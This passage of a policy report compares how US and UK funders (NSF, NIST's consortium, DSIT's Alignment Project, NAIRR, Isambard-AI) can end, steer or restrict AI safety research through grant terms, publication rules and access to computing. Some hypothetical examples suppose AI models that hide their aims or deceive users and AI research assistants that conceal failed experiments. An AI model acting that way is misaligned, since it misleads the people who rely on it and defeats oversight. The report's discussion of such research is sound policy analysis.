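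NSF has moved more cautiously. *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1* postponed a new edition of the agency's guide to proposals and awards so that the new edition could match OMB's rewrite. In June 2026, NSF announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it planned to revise its policies, and it published a draft replacement for the guide.

The current guide lists the situations in which NSF may suspend or end an award. A public comment on the website rud.is pointed out that the draft replaced this list with a reference to OMB's termination rules, without giving a date or version. If NSF kept that reference, OMB could later change the grounds for ending an NSF grant without NSF rewriting its guide.

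NSF partly retreated after receiving 3,277 public responses. The revised draft it sent to OMB on 28 October no longer included termination for convenience, according to Granted's *NSF Grants*, a blog from a company that serves grant applicants. Granted called the retreat conditional. The last comment period ran until about 27 November, so the new guide was probably not yet final in early December.

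NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026) have applied to its grants since 31 July. They incorporate OMB's current rules, including the 2020 provision that allows a grant to be ended on the basis of agency priorities. NSF's summary of the July changes covers only foreign funding and foreign recruitment programmes.

According to NSF's *Award Terms and Conditions*, the conditions apply to new grants and to "funding amendments to existing grants". A university that won a grant in 2024 and receives more money in 2026 therefore comes under the 2026 terms. If NSF later adopted termination for convenience, it could apply the clause to older projects in the same way.

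| Measure | Power over grants | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's current rules (2020 and 2024) | End an award that no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | In force |
| Executive Order 14332 | Appointee review, advisory peer review, termination for convenience in agency terms | In force as an instruction to agencies |
| OMB's proposed rule | End or suspend an award in the agency's own interest | Blocked until the end of 11 December |
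| NSF grant conditions | Incorporate OMB's current rules | In force since 31 July for new money |
| NSF's new guide | Termination for convenience in the first draft | Reportedly dropped in October |
| NASA award terms | Termination for convenience | In force |

### The Alignment Project

British officials have comparable powers over grants for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI leads a fund for this work called the Alignment Project, which the British government announced in July 2025 with £15 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By the end of the first round, the fund had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The average grant was roughly £450,000.

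The government funders include UK AISI, UKRI, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI also support the fund. OpenAI joined after the launch and contributed about £5.6 million, equal to about a fifth of the first-round awards.

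The fund's stated priorities are to find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and ways to design systems that do not try. These aims are technical, and neither is obviously partisan. But the government department that pays for many of the projects can change or end them without giving a reason.

### The department's powers over a project

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT published a 2025 sample of its standard contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, for the Alignment Project grants that the department itself funds. The sample still contains a margin comment in which a staff member asks whether one list of obligations needs changing. The agreements that researchers signed may differ, and other funders in the coalition may use their own terms.

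Under clause 2.4, DSIT may change the amount of the grant or the scope of the research by giving "reasonable written notice". Under clause 2.2, the researchers may not make changes of their own. If a team had a grant to find out whether a model hides its intentions, DSIT could rewrite the project to test whether the model can write malicious software instead. The team's remedy would be to withdraw from the grant. Under NSF's conditions, by contrast, a university has "full responsibility for the conduct of the project", even when NSF gives advice, though it needs NSF's approval to change the project's objectives.

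Clauses 3.4 to 3.7 cover outside money for the same project. The researchers must tell DSIT about any such funding they have applied for or intend to apply for. DSIT may refuse it "at its sole discretion", in which case the researchers may not accept or use it. The restriction applies only to contributions to the funded project, so the researchers could still take a charity's money for separate work. It has ordinary purposes, such as preventing two funders from paying for the same thing or keeping out a donor with a conflict of interest.

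Combined with clause 2.4, however, the rule gives DSIT considerable control. If the department cut part of a project, the team would need the department's permission before asking a charity to pay for that part. This is awkward for the researchers, because the agreement also makes them responsible for finding any money the grant does not cover.

DSIT reviews each grant monthly. Under clause 6.2, it may then raise or lower the grant, redefine the measures of success, require the team to improve its work, or end the agreement. It must consider the team's comments but does not have to accept them.

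The power to redefine success matters because a team defaults if, in DSIT's opinion, it fails to make "satisfactory progress" towards the measures. The department may then demand back everything it has paid, but if it considers the problem fixable, it must first give the team a reasonable chance to fix it. A funder acting in bad faith could still set targets that the project was never designed to meet.

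Clause 23.6 lets either side end the grant without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). The covering letter contains an instruction to replace "3 months" with 30 working days, so DSIT apparently shortened the period from three months. The clause gives both sides the same right, but the department would lose one project among dozens, while a research group might lose its only source of salaries.

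### What company money changes

Company money has helped the fund grow and brought computing that universities struggle to afford. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits at the launch. Firms that build advanced models are therefore helping to pay for research that may find faults in those models. A company has good commercial reasons to want alignment solved, because customers will not rely on a system that does not follow their instructions, but it has less reason to want a widely read paper showing that its newest model deceives its users.

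Having several funders partly limits this danger. OpenAI would gain little from blocking a study of Anthropic's models, and the government can pay for a project that no company likes. Also, only DSIT holds the powers in the sample agreement. But a company could still pressure the department by threatening to leave the fund, and researchers would be unlikely to learn of it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the safeguards. As in the Challenge Fund, Research Sponsors help shortlisted applicants, but a panel independent of them assesses the final proposals against criteria fixed in advance. Applicants must also pass due diligence checks. An expert board advises the fund. At launch, it included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser and a research scientist from Google DeepMind.

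These measures protect more against favouritism by staff than against a funder's own interests. Each funder "may review and score" applications by its own criteria, and funding partners may require extra terms from for-profit applicants. The guidance does not require a company to step aside when a proposal concerns its own models. The sample agreement's conflict-of-interest clause binds the researchers but not the funders. A short public rule on when funders must withdraw from a decision would fill much of this gap.

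### A project that loses its grant in month nine

A hypothetical two-year grant of £480,000, or £20,000 a month, pays two researchers to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. At the start of month nine, the funder announces that it is ending the grant because its priorities have changed.

Under the British sample agreement, the team gets about six weeks' notice. DSIT pays monthly in arrears, so when notice is given, the university has spent £160,000 but has probably received only £120,000 to £140,000. It can claim the rest, plus about £30,000 for the notice period, if it delivers the agreed work. It loses the remaining £290,000 of the grant.

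The university would normally have nothing to repay. If DSIT had made an exceptional advance payment, the university would have 30 days from the notice to return any money it had not spent or committed. That deadline would fall before the grant ended, because the notice period of 30 working days lasts about six weeks. DSIT will not pay redundancy costs, and it decides what happens to equipment bought with the grant. The university keeps the rights to its results and software, so the researchers could continue if they found another funder.

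The agreement is weakest on appeals. It sends most disputes to the project's managers and then to more senior contacts, but excludes disputes about DSIT's right to withhold money or end the grant. The university could go to the English courts, but it could win little money there because DSIT accepts no liability for losses from termination "for any reason".

With an NSF grant of similar size, the university would receive written notice, but the federal rules set no minimum period, so the grant could end almost at once. The university could normally keep money for costs it had properly incurred before the end date, though NSF may claim equipment bought with the grant. NSF's conditions include a "Termination Review Procedure", under which the university could ask the agency to review the decision. That review may not help much if the dispute is about what NSF's priorities are.

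If the grant also allowed termination for convenience, the university would lose its best argument, that the project still serves the agency's goals. The agency would need to show only that ending the grant was in its interest. The university also could not sue for a breach of Trump's order if an appointee had skipped a required review, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

| | NSF grant under current terms | US grant with termination for convenience | DSIT sample agreement |
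|---|---|---|---|
| Reason needed | Award no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | The agency's own interest | None |
| Notice | Written, with no fixed minimum | Can be immediate | 30 working days |
| Repayment | Normally none for costs properly incurred | Normally none for costs properly incurred | Unspent advances only |
| Appeal | NSF's review procedure, then the courts | Depends on the agency, then the courts | No complaints route; English courts |

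The British team gets more notice, with six weeks to save its data and look for money. The American team has somewhat better grounds to challenge the decision under the current terms, because NSF must at least connect it to goals or priorities.

### How much an unused clause matters

Defenders of these clauses can fairly reply that the clauses are common in public grants and do harm only when used. After a change of government or a budget cut, a department may want to stop paying for work it no longer needs. Federal purchasing contracts have long included termination for convenience, and OMB used them as its model. Presidents of both parties kept the priorities ground in the federal rules. In Britain, researchers can withdraw from an Alignment Project grant with the same notice that DSIT must give to end it. The fund's website mentions no cancelled grants, though a funder would be unlikely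 to publicise them.

The American record weakens this reply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second Trump administration has ended billions of dollars in grants, often because they did not fit its policies, and has often relied on termination clauses already in the agreements. The grants it ended in 2025 included NSF awards. Researchers who signed in 2021 or 2022 had little reason to think much about a clause on agency priorities, but a new administration was able to use that clause to end their grants without amending it.

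A clause can also influence a project even when nobody uses it. If a DSIT official suggests dropping an experiment, the team knows that the same department can end the grant in six weeks, so it may agree even if the official meant only to give friendly advice. This effect is hard to measure and is probably small where researchers trust the funder and have other funding.

Funders could keep the power to end grants and still make it less threatening. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, asked NSF to rarely end awards midway and to weigh the money already spent before doing so. In the interpretability example, an official would then have to explain why it was worth abandoning more than eight months of work, which is harder than citing a change of priorities.

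## Conditions on publication and public statements

A funder that leaves a project's subject and budget alone can still restrict what the researchers say in public. It may make them delay publishing their results, insist on approving their texts, forbid them to spend the grant on lobbying, or penalise them for harming its reputation. A refusal to approve a text may keep a finding from the public altogether, rather than just delay it. Limits on lobbying usually apply only to the funder's money. Penalties for harming the funder's reputation are the hardest to plan for, because researchers may not learn what counts as harm until they have already spoken.

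NIST delays the publication of results and approves texts in its AI Consortium. The British department DSIT limits lobbying and protects its reputation in its sample agreement for the Alignment Project.

### Delayed and excluded results

Under clause 4.5 of the consortium's 2023 agreement, members must withhold their own results until the collective results are published. Suppose ten members run the same test to see whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks. One team finishes in March and finds that it does. The others finish in September and discover that the test counted some refusals as help. If the first team had published in March, it would have raised a false alarm with NIST's name attached. A joint release also stops a company from publishing early only the results favorable to its own product.

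The delay does the most harm when the early result is right. The chatbot's users would then have gone six months without a warning, and the company might have replaced the model by the time they got one. Members bound by the clause would also have to stay silent if NIST stopped publishing the consortium's results, as CAISI has done with its own reports.

Clause 4.6 excludes the results of national-security tests. This is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could serve as instructions. But officials could use the exclusion to hide a result that embarrasses them or a supplier, and outsiders could not check without seeing the result. According to PolicyRisk, NIST planned to settle the requirements for classified and national-security work only after launching the renamed consortium, so a university could join before it knew how much of that work its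 staff could publish.

Both clauses come from the 2023 text, and the current version may differ. NIST gives its present template only to qualifying applicants.

### NIST's set sentence

In guidance dated 30 July 2026, NIST told members that the amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to a set statement. A member may say that it is collaborating with NIST on a "new measurement science" to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The statement adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and refers readers to two official notices. "Any further public statements should not be made," NIST wrote, adding that it will take "appropriate action" against members that go further. The guidance does not define that action. Since NIST pays members nothing, the most serious penalty is presumably removal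 from the consortium.

When asked whether members could write on LinkedIn that they were excited to belong, NIST replied that members may reshare published information on social media, "but only if the original source is NIST". Read literally, this rules out such a post. It would also let a member repost NIST's announcement of a new task group but not a newspaper article that questioned it.

Members seem to have had more freedom at the start. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Mastercard Join US Artificial Intelligence Safety Initiative* quoted an announcement by Amazon that closely resembles the 2026 statement, so NIST had probably supplied a template by then. But Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said in his own words that the partnership would be "critical" to building trust in AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated in June 2025, contained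 no rule on members' statements and included a promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". That promise was still on the consortium's main page in March 2026.

The approved wording has also changed with the government. Amazon said the consortium would promote "trustworthy AI and its responsible use", while the 2026 statement refers to "innovative and secure" development. A civil rights group that joined to work on trustworthy AI must now describe its membership in the current administration's terms. Members who follow the statement exactly still write "AI" because it predates the order on "Super Intelligence".

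NIST has a legitimate interest in preventing false claims of endorsement. If a company advertised its membership beside its hiring software, a buyer might assume that NIST had tested the software. The disclaimer deals with that problem, and NIST could require it and ban product claims without stopping a university from saying that a task group has not met for six months.

### Clearance of opinion articles

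NIST requires consortium members to submit draft opinion articles for clearance, but does not make clear whether the rule applies to all writing on AI or only to writing about the consortium.

The answer on resharing supports the narrower reading, that members need clearance only for articles about the consortium. That answer must also have an unstated limit, because otherwise members could not repost even unrelated material such as a weather forecast. But NIST has told members to say nothing about the consortium beyond the set statement, so there would be no permitted articles about it to clear. Either clearance is an exception to that ban, or it covers articles on other subjects. An exception seems more likely, but a cautious university lawyer could reasonably advise staff to submit everything they write on AI policy for clearance.

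It is also unclear whom the rule binds. Only organisations can be members, and the guidance does not explain when a professor who writes under her own name speaks for her university. A professor named in the university's agreement with NIST would probably ask before publishing, but a colleague in the philosophy department may never have heard of the consortium.

The clearance procedure may have less legal force than the set statement. NIST attributes the statement to the amended agreement, but introduces the procedure with "Please forward the draft text", which a member could argue is only a request. The First Amendment may also limit how far NIST can enforce the procedure, though few members would want to test this. The guidance contains no criteria for approval, no deadline and no appeal. Without a deadline, a review could delay an article about a bill until after Congress has voted on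 it, which would have the same effect as a refusal.

Members do not appear to have criticised these rules in public. This is only weak evidence that they accept them, because a public complaint about the consortium would go beyond the set statement.

### Lobbying with grant money

DSIT's sample agreement lets researchers write what they like but restricts what they may charge to the grant. Under clause 5.4, DSIT will not pay for attempts to influence Parliament, government, legislation or regulation, whether the recipient hires a lobbying firm or uses its own staff. The grant also may not cover petitions for more funding, entertaining officials to gain "undue influence", or activities "of a political or exclusively religious nature".

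On its own, this ban might prevent a team from telling members of Parliament (MPs) that a planned law rests on a technical mistake. Clauses 5.2 and 5.3 avoid this by listing many permitted costs. Researchers may use the grant to publish and publicise their results, give evidence to parliamentary select committees and respond to public consultations on relevant topics. They may also use it to meet ministers to discuss the project's progress and to give government "independent evidence-based advice" that fits the grant's objectives. The grant can also pay for receptions and dinners to explain research. Where the banned and permitted costs overlap, the permissions prevail.

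Roughly, a team could use the grant to inform but not to campaign. It could answer a consultation on how to test AI models, but not persuade fifty other organisations to send in the same answer. It could explain to officials how often its test detects a deceptive model, but not hire a lobbyist to get the test written into law. A researcher who tells officials that the law ought to require the test falls between these examples, because her advice may rest on good evidence and still be an attempt to influence legislation. She would have a strong case that the grant allowed this if she stuck to what the research supported.

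DSIT does not explain the ban in the sample, but the usual argument is that taxpayers should not pay organisations to press the government for particular policies or more public money. DSIT seems to have copied the rule from general terms for public grants rather than from any government's AI programme, since the rule's examples of permitted activities include the Royal Society's summer exhibition.

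Spending any amount on lobbying is a default, and DSIT may then suspend the grant or demand repayment. Universities can manage this risk with ordinary bookkeeping, for example by charging a researcher's day of campaigning to another account.

### Harm to the department's reputation

Bookkeeping protects recipients less against the reputation clauses. Under clause 23.1.6, a recipient defaults if it obtains "any funding" from an outside body whose activities are likely to bring the project or DSIT into disrepute. DSIT decides whether that is likely, but must act reasonably. The clause also covers money for work outside the funded project, and the recipient would normally be the whole university. A gift from such a body to the university's law school could therefore put a computer science grant at risk.

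The clause makes sense if the other funder is a fraudster or a company that intimidates its critics, but it is harder to apply to a lawful organisation that many people dislike.

Under clause 23.1.9, a recipient defaults if any director or employee acts dishonestly or negligently, or "otherwise brings the Authority [DSIT] into disrepute". The employee need not work on the project, and the clause omits the requirement that DSIT act reasonably. At a university with 10,000 employees, a historian's remark in a television interview could fall within the wording. DSIT may act once it determines that a default "has or may have occurred", so it does not have to be certain.

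An English court might well read the clause more narrowly. The words about disrepute follow a reference to dishonesty and negligence, so the university could argue that they cover only comparable misconduct. It could also argue that honest criticism does not bring a department into disrepute, since departments receive criticism every day. But the university would have to make these arguments after DSIT had stopped paying. The chance to fix a default works poorly as a safeguard when the default is a published article, because the obvious fix is to retract it.

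The clause does not mention any viewpoint, but a study that finds a government-backed model unsafe is more likely to violate it than one that finds the model safe.

Clause 2.3 adds a duty to tell DSIT immediately about any event "capable of damaging" its reputation or the project's. Read literally, this could include the team's own forthcoming paper. DSIT would have no right to stop publication, but it would have time to prepare a response or give notice that it was ending the grant.

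DSIT could remove most of the risk by adding that honest research, evidence to Parliament and lawful criticism do not count as disrepute. DSIT already lets researchers spend the grant on the first two, so it would give up little.

### Four cases

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to four things a safety researcher might do. For an American researcher, the equivalent of the minister's bill is a bill that the president supports.

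| Case | NIST consortium | DSIT sample agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paper finding that a government-backed model is unsafe | Independent work: apparently allowed. Consortium work: delayed under the 2023 text. National-security tests: excluded | Allowed, and the grant may pay for it. DSIT judges any harm to its reputation |
| Opinion article against the minister's bill | Unclear whether NIST must clear it | Allowed with other money. Lobbying with grant money forbidden. DSIT judges any harm to its reputation |
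| Evidence to a legislative committee | Not mentioned, but no exception to the set statement | Allowed, and the grant may pay for evidence to select committees. DSIT judges any harm to its reputation |
| Second grant from a campaign group | No restriction in the guidance | Same project: DSIT may refuse it. Other work: allowed unless DSIT reasonably expects disrepute |

If a consortium member's independent paper used a test that a task group had devised, readers would need to know where the test came from and how the group had checked it. Those details go beyond the set statement, so the authors would have to either leave them out or ask NIST for permission to include them. Omitting a method's origin is bad science. NIST would probably grant permission, but the guidance does not promise that it will.

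The British team would not have to submit its manuscript to DSIT. The sample agreement defines "Publication" to include any comment on the project or the department, but the publicity clause never uses the term, which may be left over from a template. The team would have to acknowledge DSIT's support in the paper. It would need written consent only to disclose confidential information that belongs to DSIT, such as an unpublished test that the AI Security Institute had shared. The definition of confidential information includes information "developed by the Parties" during the project, which could be read to cover the team's own results. But the researchers own the rights in the results, and the agreement lists publication as a proper use of the grant.

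If the researcher writes the opinion article on a Saturday, without using the grant, the lobbying ban does not apply. If she writes it during hours that the grant pays for, an article on what her experiments imply for the bill could pass as publicising research, but one that urges readers to write to their MPs would probably count as lobbying. Under either set of rules she might worry about how officials would react, but the British rules at least make clear that nobody has to approve her draft.

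Giving evidence to a committee is the easiest of the British cases, though the permission has a small gap. It covers select committees by name, which scrutinise government departments, but a different kind of committee usually examines bills line by line. A team invited to one of those would have to rely on the broader permission to share information with Parliament. In the United States, a senator might ask a witness from a member university whether the consortium had stopped working on fairness. Taken literally, the guidance would allow the witness to reply only with the set statement, though NIST probably did not have testimony in mind when it wrote the rule.

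Suppose the campaign group wants a pause in the development of advanced AI and offers a British university £50,000 to study public attitudes. If the group publishes reports and holds peaceful marches, DSIT, acting reasonably, could hardly call its activities disreputable. It would have a better argument if the group's members had broken into an AI company's offices. But DSIT can make that judgement after the university has taken the money. A prudent university would therefore ask DSIT first, which would give the department an informal veto over money for a project it does not fund.

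### Enforcement

There is no publicly known case of NIST punishing a member for a statement, or of DSIT using either reputation clause against an Alignment Project team. NIST's guidance was about four months old in early December 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how strictly the agency will apply it. A funder can also enforce such rules with a telephone call, and a researcher who then withdraws an article has little reason to publicise the call.

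Formal action would be easier to trace in Britain. Researchers consent in advance to DSIT publishing their agreements and any agreed changes, with confidential information removed. The public can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the agreement leaves DSIT to decide which information is exempt.

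## Who gets public computing time, and for what

Researchers who dislike a funder's terms can look for money elsewhere, but few can find another supercomputer. Some safety experiments need only a laptop and a chatbot account, but others require control of the model itself. To find out whether a test can detect deception, a team might train one copy of a model to hide an aim, train another copy without that aim, and compare the internal workings of the two. AI companies seldom let outsiders retrain or inspect their best models in this way, so the team has to run an openly available model on borrowed processors. The model has to be fairly large, because a test that works on a tiny one may fail on the systems people use.

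At an illustrative price of £2 per GPU hour, 300,000 hours would cost £600,000, more than the average Alignment Project grant of roughly £450,000. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), many researchers lack the access they need to do their work fully. A government with a supercomputer can therefore influence which experiments happen by favouring some topics, even if its terms of use restrict no one.

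### What NAIRR has favoured

NAIRR matches researchers with computers, data and AI models that federal agencies, companies and charities supply. NSF leads the programme, which began as a pilot in January 2024. In NSF's launch announcement, President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, called it progress on the president's "goal to advance responsible AI".

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, open until 1 March 2024 according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024), was mainly about safety. Its theme was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from the title of Biden's executive order of October 2023. The call invited projects on interpretability, privacy, resistance to attack, testing AI systems, improving accuracy while "controlling bias", and ensuring that models respect "societal values" and safety guarantees. Reviewers judged proposals partly on how well they fit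 the theme. Projects on health care, the environment or education were a lower priority.

Safety lost this special place within months, while Biden was still president. In May 2024 NAIRR opened a general call with 13 focus areas, including one on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy and another on climate (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*). By January 2026 NAIRR had six focus areas, and none mentioned safety or climate. The closest to safety was for methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust" (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*).

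These lists are funding priorities rather than binding conditions. The first list followed a president's programme as clearly as the current one does. A researcher who studies deception can still apply under interpretability or trust. Someone who studies whether chatbots give poorer people worse advice has a weaker claim to computing time, although NAIRR may consider other AI projects "secondarily".

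Some safety-related work still gets public computing time. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* featured a University of Louisiana at Lafayette team that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and a Northeastern University project that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. NSF chose these for a showcase of five projects, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is.

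### How NAIRR reviews requests

Applicants must work through an eligible US-based organisation. Their project must involve AI and use its computing time within 12 months, and they must make the results openly available. Proposals can be up to three pages long, and at least two reviewers assess each one. A committee then matches successful proposals with machines and may change the amount of computing time. Applicants should get a decision within three months. The steps Dahan and colleagues described do not include approval by a political appointee, which Trump's order of August 2025 requires for NSF grants.

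Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the matching committee. If a team plans to show that a company's model deceives its users, someone from that company may see the plan before the work begins. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from the other partners. This protects the team but rules out credits from the company whose model the team wants to test.

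### What the companies attach

Some companies have tied their contributions to particular uses, as FedScoop reported when the pilot began. NSF's list of pledges includes up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on "AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts". OpenAI offered another $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minorities. Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. Meta's support for work on its Llama models must be consistent with its licences.

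OpenAI's pledge does not depend on the government's view of safety, so it could support topics that NAIRR no longer names. But such credits pay for queries to a company's models, which are useful for testing a model's answers but much less useful for examining its internal workings.

Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the pilot, along with tools for research on subjects such as fairness and privacy. In a separate "deep partnership", it offered up to $3.5 million in credits for scientific problems it had chosen, including drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. This commercial condition has much the same effect as a political one on an applicant whose topic Microsoft did not choose.

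Donated computing can also run out. Nvidia pledged $24 million of time on its cloud service, but by January 2026 that service and those of Amazon and Google were "on pause" for NAIRR users. Dahan and colleagues did not say why, and the companies may have supplied all they had promised.

### The new operations centre

In September 2026 NSF announced a centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, with $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, by NSF's count. Bruch's figure of about 900 also includes educators.

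The centre's budget is about $7 million a year and pays for coordination, a website and user support. NSF will not let the centre spend it on research or on the machines that researchers use. Within a year, the centre must submit a plan for handling requests for computing time, so the review process may change.

The centre's own funding depends partly on "NAIRR priorities", which gives NSF and its partner agencies some influence over that plan. NSF will review the centre after 24 months and then decide how much support it gets for the remaining years. NSF suggested patents, start-ups, jobs and papers at leading AI conferences as possible measures of success. If the centre expects NSF to count start-ups, it has a reason to prefer projects that might produce them. The centre could propose other measures, such as the number of security flaws its users find, because one of NAIRR's four official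 goals is to advance interpretability, security and trust.

The centre must also set up a forum in which users elect a chair and a board. They can report problems to the centre but do not control who gets computing time. Ashley Atkins, the centre's deputy director, has said the centre is specifically aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Energy Department to combine supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The department runs the US national laboratories, which have some of the largest public supercomputers in the world.

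Agencies in the mission must use the platform for research that fits a list of national challenges. The order called for at least 20 challenges, drawn from areas including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The order does not name AI safety, though agencies could propose further challenges. The energy secretary must update the list each year to reflect, among other things, the administration's research priorities. The secretary may put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations.

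The Genesis Mission is therefore more openly political than NAIRR. A safety team's best chance of getting computing time would be to make itself useful to the mission. Under the order, AI agents would test hypotheses and run experiments, so the department has good reason to check whether those agents make up results. A team studying how a model comes to have hidden aims would have to connect its work to a listed challenge.

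The order requires the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users but leaves the procedures to the energy secretary. It also calls for strict rules on how outside partners use data, models and computers. These rules could affect NAIRR, because the Energy Department has pledged it time on a supercomputer and on experimental AI machines. If the department moved such machines onto the Genesis platform, researchers might have to meet the platform's security standards and work on the topics chosen for it.

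### Three British calls

Britain's AIRR began with a clearer commitment to safety. Its main machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,444 GPUs. The description of the original grant, from October 2023, promised support for research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, "particularly AI safety" (University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*). The access principles in the university's *Schedule 1* put AI safety research first among the machine's purposes.

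The UK government's later calls had other priorities. Its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was open for only a week. The *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (November 2025) and the *AI open access call* (summer 2026) both took their topics from the government's AI for Science strategy.

| | Sovereign AI, June 2025 | AI for Science, November 2025 | AI open access, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
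| Priority areas | Fundamental AI, especially embodied AI; biosciences; materials; defence and national security | Materials; fusion; medicine; engineering biology; quantum technology; AI-driven discovery | The same six areas, with a broader description of AI for discovery |
| GPU hours per project | Not stated | 200,000 to 1 million | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
| Applicants | Universities and public research bodies | Also charities and businesses | Universities, businesses, public bodies and others |
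| Assessors | Independent AI researchers | Independent researchers and computing experts | Other applicants |

None of the three calls lists AI safety as a priority area. In June 2025 a safety team could have applied under fundamental AI research, and a study of how models might help attackers could have fit under defence. The November call had no such general category. In 2026 the category "AI for scientific discovery" included new algorithms and software tools, which gave safety researchers a somewhat better opportunity to apply. That category also absorbed an earlier route for general AI research, which had offered up to 150,000 GPU hours to projects that would "expand AI capabilities", according to a notice reposted by Startup Networks.

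Smaller projects can also use the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* page lists no priority areas for it. That could be enough time for a pilot study, but a team could not easily combine thirty such awards to run a large experiment, because UKRI requires each application from the same researcher to stand alone.

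The government's priorities also affected access before these calls. When UKRI looked for early pilot projects, it sent their details to a DSIT panel that checked for a range of topics, including "links to government missions" (UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*).

The access principles for Isambard-AI also list UK AISI, under its earlier name of Frontier Model Taskforce, among the public bodies that the machine should serve, but they do not reserve a share of computing time for the institute. According to *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides from the British research council STFC, UKRI manages the allocation and has discretion over priorities. UKRI could therefore presumably give the institute time without an open call, so the lack of a safety category in the calls may matter less to the government's own researchers than to outsiders. An outside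 team might get computing through a UK AISI grant, but the institute would have to approve its project.

### A deception study in the 2026 call

Suppose a university team studying deceptive behaviour in models requested 300,000 GPU hours from the summer 2026 call. This is 3.75% of the 8 million hours on offer. It would use all of Isambard-AI for about 55 hours or, more realistically, 34 of its GPUs continuously for a year.

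UKRI first checks that each proposal is eligible and within the call's remit. It could reject the project at this stage because of the government's priorities, before any scientist has judged it. A proposal to find out whether language models hide their aims might not count as AI for scientific discovery. The team would have a much better case if it studied whether AI research assistants conceal failed experiments from the scientists who use them. That question is worthwhile, but it differs somewhat from the one the team wanted to answer.

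Other applicants then review the proposal. Each applicant receives up to five proposals, and UKRI rejects anyone who misses the review deadline. It divides applicants into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. The reviewers could include fusion physicists or medical researchers who know little about deception in AI. They judge how well a project fits the priority areas, whether its results are credible, how ambitious it is, whether the team has used GPUs before and needs more of them, and how it will handle ethical issues. The safety team might do well on ethics and ambition, but the first criterion requires even an independent scientist to score the project against the government's priorities.

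UKRI next sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets time first, and UKRI can draw lots if there isn't enough for every project in it. UKRI may also draw lots in the middle tier until the hours run out. Each pool has its own budget, but the guidance does not give the amounts. Suppose the team's pool has 2 million hours and the top tier takes 1.4 million. If the team's project is one of six in the middle tier that each need 300,000 hours, there is only enough time for two, so a draw would give the team a one-in-three chance.

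Drawing lots helps an unfashionable project that reaches the draw, because neither reviewers nor officials can then choose a more popular one over it. It cannot help a project that UKRI has already ruled out of remit or that reviewers have put in the bottom tier.

A joint team from UKRI and the ministry makes the final decision. UKRI's June 2026 notice named the ministry as DSIT, but by September the guidance named the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Ministry officials can also see the applications and take part in the assessment. Political priorities could help or hurt the safety team at this point. They might help, for example, if ministers had become worried about deceptive AI. The guidance does not specify whether officials may depart from the reviewers' tiers or the result of a draw, and it allows changes to the assessment process.

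If the team wins access, UKRI and BIST can still pause it for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". The guidance does not define these terms. An epidemic would be an uncontroversial example of an urgent national requirement, but the phrase could also cover a minister's favoured AI project. Officials promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A team that regularly saves its work would have to repeat little computation, but the contract of the researcher running the experiment could end during a three-month pause. The team would be unlikely to get compensation, because the University of Bristol accepts no liability for losses caused by withdrawing the system.

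### What users agree to

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* are a contract with each user's institution, which the user accepts with a click. Users may run only the project the university has approved, must share useful results with the public, and may not use the machine commercially. The commercial ban is hard to reconcile with the 2026 call, which invited industrial research and the early development of AI products, so companies may need separate terms.

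The duty to publish helps safety researchers whose findings embarrass the government. It could be awkward for a team that finds a reliable way to make models deceive people, because the terms have no explicit exception for dangerous results. The team could argue that it may publish the finding without the method.

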